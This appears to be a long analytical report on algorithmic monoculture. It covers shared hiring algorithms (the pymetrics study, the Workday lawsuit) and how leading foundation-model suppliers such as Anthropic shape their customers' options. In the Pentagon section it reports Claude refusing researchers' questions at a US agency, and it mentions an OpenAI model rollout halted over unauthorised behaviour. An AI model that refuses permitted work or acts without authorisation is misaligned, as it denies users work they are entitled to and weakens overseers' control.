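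In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They divided the proportion of people whom every system failed by the proportion expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, and their failures are independent, the expected proportion whom both fail is 1%. If both actually fail the same 3%, the ratio is 3.

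In one experiment, researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance from US census records. In some sets, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in others, each model learned from a separate sample. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often but left their accuracy about the same, so an employer checking only accuracy would have missed the difference. The overlap in failures was greater for individuals than for racial groups.

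Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. On photographs of faces, the failures of models built on a shared foundation model overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. On language tasks, overlap was greatest when the researchers left the foundation model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights produced no more overlap than ordinary fine-tuning. The proportion of weights that two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail the same people, although none of these models had screened real job applicants.

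### Four million applications to one vendor

Four of the five researchers then worked with the labour researcher Sarah Bana on real hiring data. The vendor pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection, since positions received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the model didn't recommend. By this standard, the models rejected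 41.8% of applications.

Most of the employers used different models built in the same way from the same games. Only 42 models served positions at more than one company, and few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. But pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, so one bad session might have affected someone's applications for most of a year.

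### Racial disparities that the averages hid

US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to look for discrimination in hiring. A position has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so pymetrics passes the test, as its researchers had reported.

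Averages over many positions can hide large racial differences within each one. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The warehouse model recommends 70 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones, while the finance model recommends 30 and 50. Each group's overall recommendation rate is 50%, but in finance the rate for Black applicants is only 60% of the rate for white applicants.

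US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so the researchers tested the positions separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

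The 26% and 15% figures are proportions of applications, although the team's public summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives them as proportions of applicants.

These results already allow for the few positions, among so many, that would fail the test by chance. They may understate the problem, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race and the researchers left out positions with too little data. The cause is less certain. In an interview (Smith's *Q&A*, 2026), Bana guessed that some behaviour in the games stands in for race. One game measures risk-taking by having people pop balloons, and she noted that risk means something different to a person living in poverty. The models also learned from each firm's existing workforce, which may not have been very diverse.

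Failing the four-fifths rule can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The disparities also don't show that sharing a vendor made discrimination worse, since they might have been larger if each of the 156 employers had used a different vendor. But because they shared one, a single way of building models, with any bias it had, reached all of them.

### Rejected by every position

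The evidence on systemic rejection is more directly relevant to the effects of sharing an algorithm. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will be rejected everywhere they apply by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used each position's rejection rate to calculate how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, four independent positions would all reject the same person about 3% of the time, and ten would do so about 0.02% of the time. The researchers used the actual rates, which varied, and found more systemic rejection than this baseline predicted at every number of applications.

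But this baseline treats all applicants as equally good. Some people will do badly with any employer, just as unrelated AI models all miss some hard questions. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection each time, while the other half are weak and have a 64% chance. Even if every decision is otherwise independent, about 8% of people who apply to four positions will be rejected from all of them, which is close to the 10% in the data. With ten applications, only 0.6% will be. To reach 4%, nearly every model would have to reject the same small group of people. Those people might be unsuited to the jobs, or the games might measure them wrongly in the same way each time. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no independent measure of ability.

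Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, systemic rejection was close to the independent baseline. For example, the baseline predicted that 6.4% of applicants with ten applications would hear from nobody, and 3.2% did. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra rejection in their own data may be specific to using one vendor.

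The comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive, apart from traits such as race, sex and age, so few differences in ability could lead employers to reject the same people. Real applicants differ much more, and some would probably be rejected everywhere even if each employer decided independently. Bana acknowledged in the interview that the study contains no causal evidence. The 4% figure also comes from a small sample, about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

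### Testing applicants against jobs they never applied for

The researchers also wanted to know whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. Ordinary hiring records don't show this, but a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results. The researchers therefore asked pymetrics to run the results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its other models, and got usable scores for 939 people on 495 models.

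Every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models, about 11%. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers drew up a more realistic list for each person. If anyone in the data had applied to both model X and model Y, a person who had applied to X could also have Y on their list. The lists averaged 145 models per person, up from the 1.23 that people had actually applied to. The researchers then picked models at random from each list to see how many applications a person would need.

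Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications through one vendor, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The exact number of applications is uncertain, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. A recommendation only gets an applicant as far as a human recruiter, so getting a job would take more applications.

These results may not hold for other vendors, especially those that screen applicants with résumés instead of games. The data also stop in 2022. Vendors have since begun to build screening tools on language models, which tend to share errors even when different companies make the models.

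### Why the number of jobs matters

One vendor's models can reject the same people at many employers without leaving more people out of work. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual objection overlooks this. If employers fill 90 jobs from 100 applicants, ten people will miss out whichever algorithms the employers use. Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem.

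Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates, A, B and C. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C is left jobless only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. If the firms use separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs. C is left jobless in the six pairs where Firm 1 ranks A first and Firm 2 ranks B above C, and in the six where Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C. C's chance of being jobless is therefore 12 in 36, or one in three, the same as with a shared ranking.

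The objection would hold if each firm hired everyone whose score passed a fixed mark, because separate algorithms would give people more chances to pass. But firms would then be creating more jobs just because they used different software, which Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect. The one exception they allow is that some vacancies might go unfilled if every firm pursues the same few people.

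Sharing an algorithm could still change who misses out. Even with separate algorithms, people can miss out without any algorithm ranking them low. If each firm hires one person and each algorithm puts a different person first, someone whom every algorithm ranks second will be jobless. Still, a minority group seems safer facing 90 algorithms than one, since 90 are unlikely to share the same prejudice. According to Hedden and Raghavan, whether sharing raises or lowers the risk to a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while separate algorithms might not.

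They also argue that bias is easier to find and remove when a single ranking determines who gets hired. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Researchers could examine 156 employers at once because one vendor held all the records, which would have been nearly impossible if each employer had used its own software. But pymetrics' own earlier published analysis had found no problem because it averaged over all the positions. A shared vendor makes a thorough check easier, but someone still has to do it. Because pymetrics built many models, removing the bias would also mean correcting each affected one.

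### Being considered and being hired

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a harm. The pymetrics study counts people whom no model recommended. Unlike the number of jobs, that number isn't fixed, because employers could have recruiters read applications from a wider range of people without hiring more people.

In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if a person will consider their application. She would prefer individual firms to add some randomness to their screening, so that the same people aren't always rejected at the first stage. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants can have a chance without reaching a human reviewer, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice and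 confidence, but they think being considered is often worth little to applicants who don't get the job, particularly if they never learn that they were considered.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply is persuasive for a single vacancy, but less so for someone who applies for jobs month after month, because one person's long unemployment can do more damage than the same number of jobless months spread over several people. They answer that separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets nothing. If both rankings are reversed the next year, B still gets nothing. If the firms shared one ranking, the candidate in last place would get nothing, so a change in who came last would always change who missed out.

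They add that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings would change over time. At pymetrics, though, an applicant's results stayed the same for up to 330 days, whatever the applicant learned or did.

### Combining many algorithms into one

The stronger arguments against sharing an algorithm concern how much employers know about candidates. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a market with many firms and more candidates than jobs. Each algorithm's score is a candidate's true quality plus a random error. If all firms share one algorithm, who gets work depends on its errors. If they use separate algorithms with independent errors, a candidate needs only one high score to get an offer, and each candidate's best score tends to include a lucky error. When there are many firms and very large errors are rare, these lucky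 errors are about the same size for everyone, so the best candidates get the jobs. When very large errors are common, hiring depends on luck, and in the limit it becomes random.

Candidates who get work may prefer a shared algorithm, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. Sending out more applications also helps less than when firms use separate algorithms, which reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many firms.

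Hedden and Raghavan reply that one algorithm can use everyone's information. They simulated 1,000 candidates under three arrangements: one ordinary shared algorithm, separate algorithms for each firm, and a shared ensemble that averaged the separate algorithms' scores. The ensemble produced the best hires on average. The separate algorithms did almost as well, and the ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse. A single score in their simulation had a typical error of 0.5, but the average of ten would have an error of about 0.16.

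That calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, averaging ten scores would reduce the typical error only to about 0.34. Hedden and Raghavan point out that correlated errors also weaken Peng and Garg's case for separate algorithms, since hiring managers have similar prejudices and algorithms learn from similar data.

It is unclear whether anyone would build such an ensemble. One employer might give a personality test while another looks at applicants' social media, and a vendor would have to collect both for every applicant. To include the judgement of hiring managers at many firms, it would have to ask them all, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan admit these difficulties but expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They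 cite a later theorem that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible. That still allows a large loss, but they expect a much smaller one outside unusual cases.

Their argument therefore works less well as a description of the products employers can buy than as a reply to the claim that sharing an algorithm must be worse. The pymetrics models all relied on the same set of games, so combining them would not have added the information in a résumé or an interview.

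### What employers never learn about the people they reject

Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection the most convincing. An employer learns how good someone is by hiring them. If an algorithm underrates certain kinds of candidates and nobody hires them, employers don't get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a few disappointing hires will lead an employer to wrongly give up on graduates of a new training course. If all employers share their records and follow one algorithm, there is a 20% chance that they all give up. If five groups of employers keep separate records and each has an independent 20% chance of giving up, all five will do so only about 0.03% of the time. Otherwise, at least one group will keep hiring the graduates and find out that they are good.

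Hedden and Raghavan proved a more general version of this result for a choice between two options when everyone picks whatever looks best at the time. The effect is milder in hiring because one person can't work for every firm, so some firms have to take their second or tenth choice and learn about people they would otherwise have ignored. But in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one. Firms hired better people with an ensemble that combined all their initial information than with either of these, and the ensemble was about as good as separate algorithms at revealing the best candidates.

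A shared algorithm can also be designed to select some applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that employers would want an algorithm that deliberately passes over the most promising candidate to learn about others, though they note that large online platforms already run such experiments. In Smith's interview, Bana advised employers to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. That would show whether the algorithm is rejecting good people and give some applicants the human consideration that Creel wants for them.

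### Mobley v. Workday

A US court now has to consider whether hundreds of employers used the same screening system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after companies that used its hiring software had turned him down more than 100 times. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection came in the middle of a weekend night, which made him suspect that no person had read his application.

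In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue, partly because Workday could plausibly have been acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for people with age discrimination claims to join the case together, and more than 15,000 have done so. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss a claim that the software filters applicants by signs such as gaps in their work history, which could count against those who have been ill. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

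In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of a much larger class of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). That class could include millions of people. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, their main argument is that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so the court can decide once whether that design discriminates.

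Workday replied on 10 November that there was no such common system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on the court filings, the case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits the job, and one searches for past applicants. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. Workday also says that most customers never used the résumé comparison, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

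Workday also says that the plaintiffs' statements describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, fewer than one in five of those employers could have used the disputed algorithms on the plaintiffs, though all of them used Workday's software. Employers can use the same system to receive applications without using the same model to score them, and applicants usually can't tell whether employers share only the system or the model too.

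Workday also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. That is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications for any job end that way. A useful comparison would need each group's rejection rates for applicants of different ages and races. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages.

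These are one side's arguments, and the court has not yet ruled on them. Lin has set a hearing on both of Workday's filings for 9 March 2027.

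## What a leading AI firm decides for those who depend on it

A company that supplies a foundation model makes decisions that its customers can't undo. Once its model is the usual choice, each of these decisions affects thousands of organisations at once, even if the model has no flaw. The company can still say that its customers decide how to use the model, much as Workday says that its customers, not Workday, make the hiring decisions.

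### Decisions that customers can't undo

The supplier decides how its model behaves by default. The US government gave a court evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, adds in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved such refusals. An agency can write its own instructions for Claude, but only Anthropic can retrain it.

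The supplier also decides when to release a version and when to withdraw it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Halting the rollout may well have been the right decision, but customers waiting for the model had no say in it, just as ChatGPT's users had no say in the GPT-4o update of 2025 or its withdrawal. Withdrawing an old version can be more disruptive than delaying a new one, because customers have to retest their products by the supplier's deadline.

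A leading firm can forbid uses that the law allows, choose who gets its strongest models first, and speed up or slow down the development of new ones. It may also control something that its rivals' products share, as Anthropic did with the official MCP kits, whose default it declined to change.

### The dispute over military use

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War (date from Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The two sides later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans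 and fully autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* recounts that the Pentagon wouldn't accept any limits set by a private contractor.

Each side has a reasonable case. The department answers to elected officials and the courts, and it feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. A refusal that Claude learned in training could appear in every copy the military used, which would make it a common-cause failure. But suppliers can normally choose what they sell, and Anthropic's two exceptions left most military uses open.

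On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department could have stopped buying from the company without this step, but the designation also let it keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Anthropic sued that month over what it called an "unlawful campaign of retaliation".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar risks from "any person".

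Anthropic won the case on Section 3252. Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, blocked the government's measures in March. She called punishing the company for drawing public attention to the dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). Her August ruling made the block permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes her conclusion that the government couldn't "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".

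Anthropic lost the case on the 2018 act. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under that act. The court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. It relied on Claude's refusals and on Anthropic's statement that one potential operation would break its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act, like Section 3252, requires malicious intent.

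The difference between the laws explains most, but not all, of the split. Lin found that the department had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part. Both courts considered the same events and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

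The appeals court's reasoning could affect other suppliers too. The court treated a supplier's influence on a model's behaviour through training as a possible security risk, even if the supplier can't access the model after delivery. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the government could now use the 2018 act against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

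By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision. Until it wins, the department can keep Claude out of defence contracts under the 2018 act, though Lin's order still blocks the designation under Section 3252. That is why Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, could insist after one of Lin's rulings that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

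### How replaceable Claude was

Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes, in discussing Lin's first ruling, that the department was always free to buy its AI elsewhere. Removing Claude from existing systems was a bigger job. The department had until 30 September, nearly seven months after the designation, to end all its Anthropic-related activities. That deadline is only weak evidence of how hard the work was, since officials may have allowed more or less time than engineers needed.

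Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. The department asked some of them to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, and National Law Review advises contractors to look for indirect uses too. A contractor that had never dealt with Anthropic might still have bought a programming tool that runs on Claude, just as Composer 2's first customers were using Kimi without knowing it. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, which gives them some time to look.

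Large customers can leave a leading supplier, but removing a shared engine takes longer than ending purchases of it. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the supply chain risk designation also hurt Anthropic by making it harder for the company to work with government clients and compete.

### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models because the skill that lets them find flaws in a bank's software for the bank's engineers is equally useful to a thief. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

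Since 9 November, Anthropic has offered one underlying model in two forms. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company said that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

An organisation without access to Mythos can still use Fable, and for most work it probably loses little. But if a small hospital wants to test its own network for weaknesses, Fable's safeguards might block the test because they may not be able to distinguish the hospital's engineer from an intruder. A security company with access to Mythos could do the test for a fee. Even if Anthropic restricts access only to prevent misuse, its decisions can therefore give some security companies an advantage over competitors.

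Everyone else may still benefit from what the approved organisations do. If one of them used Mythos to find a flaw like ShadowMQ in a widely used inference engine, everyone who installed the fix would be safer. But the approved organisations have less reason to examine software they don't use, such as a scheduling program sold only to small clinics. They also have limited time to act before a rival or an open model matches Mythos.

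The developer gets access to any new model first. Anthropic has delayed the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Under a rule that Amodei announced on 30 November, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. After that, the rule would let Anthropic do so even if its customers were still waiting for the model.

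### The argument for a clear leader

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can do more good at the front of the field than outside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this idea a "Race to the Top". The company shows that a safe practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes its rivals to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

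There is some evidence that rivals do copy. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both promises but thought neither company had fully kept its promise. He also pointed out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei accepts. If so, setting an example doesn't by itself justify racing to be first.

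Unlike a good example, a lead gives a company time. Suppose the leading company is L months ahead of its closest rival and stops work for t months. If the rival keeps its pace, the next dangerous capability arrives later by t or L months, whichever is smaller. A company with a three-month lead that stops for six weeks delays the capability by six weeks and keeps about half its lead. If it stops for a year, the delay is only three months, because the rival reaches the capability first. If the two companies are level, neither can delay the capability by stopping alone.

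A clear leader can slow the whole field without anyone else's agreement, but by no more than its lead. Amodei described US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". In his first essay on the subject, he had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", which no company could achieve alone.

The calculation assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They train on American models' outputs and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If the leaders slowed down, their followers would have less to copy and might slow down too. A pause could then last longer than L without the leader losing its place. However, ChinaTalk's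 estimates are for whole countries, and a rival in San Francisco may depend less on copying.

### Six weeks and three days

The most recent test of this argument is the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was very substantial when competitors were so close.

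The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much Anthropic's postponement of one training run delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model behind the estimate slightly underestimated the delay. The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff can make up most of the lost time by improving existing models and preparing for the next one.

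The 14-day rule may do more, because it would apply to one model after another. If it took six more generations of models to reach some dangerous level, and all capabilities research stopped for 14 days after each, the total delay would be 84 days. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the real delay would be shorter. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated a delay of 37 days for superintelligence. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks.

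Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, still well short of the extra year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

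These estimates measure time, but Anthropic said its purpose was to make the next model safer. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. That work might remove a flaw before any product inherits it, and would make the weights harder to steal. A three-day delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities could therefore be worth much more than it sounds, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it is.

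Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay either. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for training to begin. The newsletter does believe there was a delay, because Anthropic told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so customers have felt little effect so far.

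### The argument against a clear leader

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's three charges, which are that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting its own progress towards such AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

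More than 1,000 people have signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Such a mixed group is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, but the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, says they share a fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

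Hendrycks's objection would apply to any leader, however good its intentions. If a company believes the world is safer with it in front, almost anything that keeps it there can seem justified, including risks it would criticise in a rival. Its rivals can reason in the same way. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the Race to the Top pushes other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, said both companies were more focused on beating each other than on safety.

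Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It had addressed some of the same concerns two months earlier in its answer to Coxon. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or add safeguards. Amodei answered part of the first charge in his essay of 30 November, where he wrote that the Race to the Top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

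The two sides agree on more facts than their language suggests. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and the Center accepts in its statement that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They disagree about whether Anthropic's example and research do enough good to make up for the extra speed, and neither side has measured that.

*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the Center's newsletter, describes the reasoning that pause commitments would make a company fall behind its rivals without reducing the overall risk much. The Center objects that loosening these commitments speeds up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own anyway. So it can still be cautious, but it now chooses when, instead of being bound by a promise. A promise would be more useful to everyone who depends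 on Anthropic, because they could plan around it and notice if the company broke it.

The Center also argues that Anthropic has power over its critics, because its leadership is roughly the sole funder of AI safety organisations and this discourages them from speaking out. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so their influence may grow. "Sole funder" is a strong claim from an organisation campaigning against the company, and several well-known safety researchers signed the statement. But safety organisations do have an incentive to stay quiet, and this matters more when many products share the company's models.

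### What limits the leader

Rivals are the most immediate limit on a leading firm's influence, and they weaken its good restrictions as much as its bad ones. Anthropic's ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons keeps AI out of those weapons only if other capable suppliers refuse too. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies that once broadly prohibited military work and have since changed their minds.

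Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit a leader in a different way. A company with its own copy can fine-tune it, and no supplier can take it away. The French developer Mistral made this case to Axios and warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells such models. Open release also has a drawback, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Chinese developers make many open models, and if ChinaTalk is right, they would be about twice as far behind without American leaders to follow. Open models are therefore a better defence against a leader that withdraws a version or changes its terms than against one that stops publishing work others can learn from.

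Large customers can write limits into their contracts, but the Pentagon couldn't get Anthropic to give up its exceptions. The $200 million contract was worth about a quarter of 1% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares in November. The designation put far more pressure on the company than losing the contract did, because it could also drive away other customers. Few buyers have that kind of power, and a hospital or a small software company usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms or choose another model.

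The leading company has also changed quickly, as when Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's payment records. A leader that expects to be overtaken has good reason to treat its customers well, and customers whose software works with several models can leave fairly easily. But a lead of a few months gives a company only a few weeks to be cautious. If the gap between companies narrows, customers will depend less on any one company's decisions, but each company will lose more by slowing down alone.

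## How law and outside auditors can oversee a shared supplier

A hospital that has to accept an AI supplier's standard terms can't inspect the supplier's model or demand changes to it. A regulator might do both on behalf of all the supplier's customers, and an outside auditor might at least inspect the model. The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators both powers.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

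The EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they must all document their models for authorities or for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its supplier must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

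The legal definition of systemic risk nearly covers the danger of a shared engine. It includes serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on the model. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Helping someone make a biological weapon clearly qualifies, but a tendency to misread a certain medical question might not, even if it appears in a hundred hospitals' products, because a much weaker model could have the same flaw.

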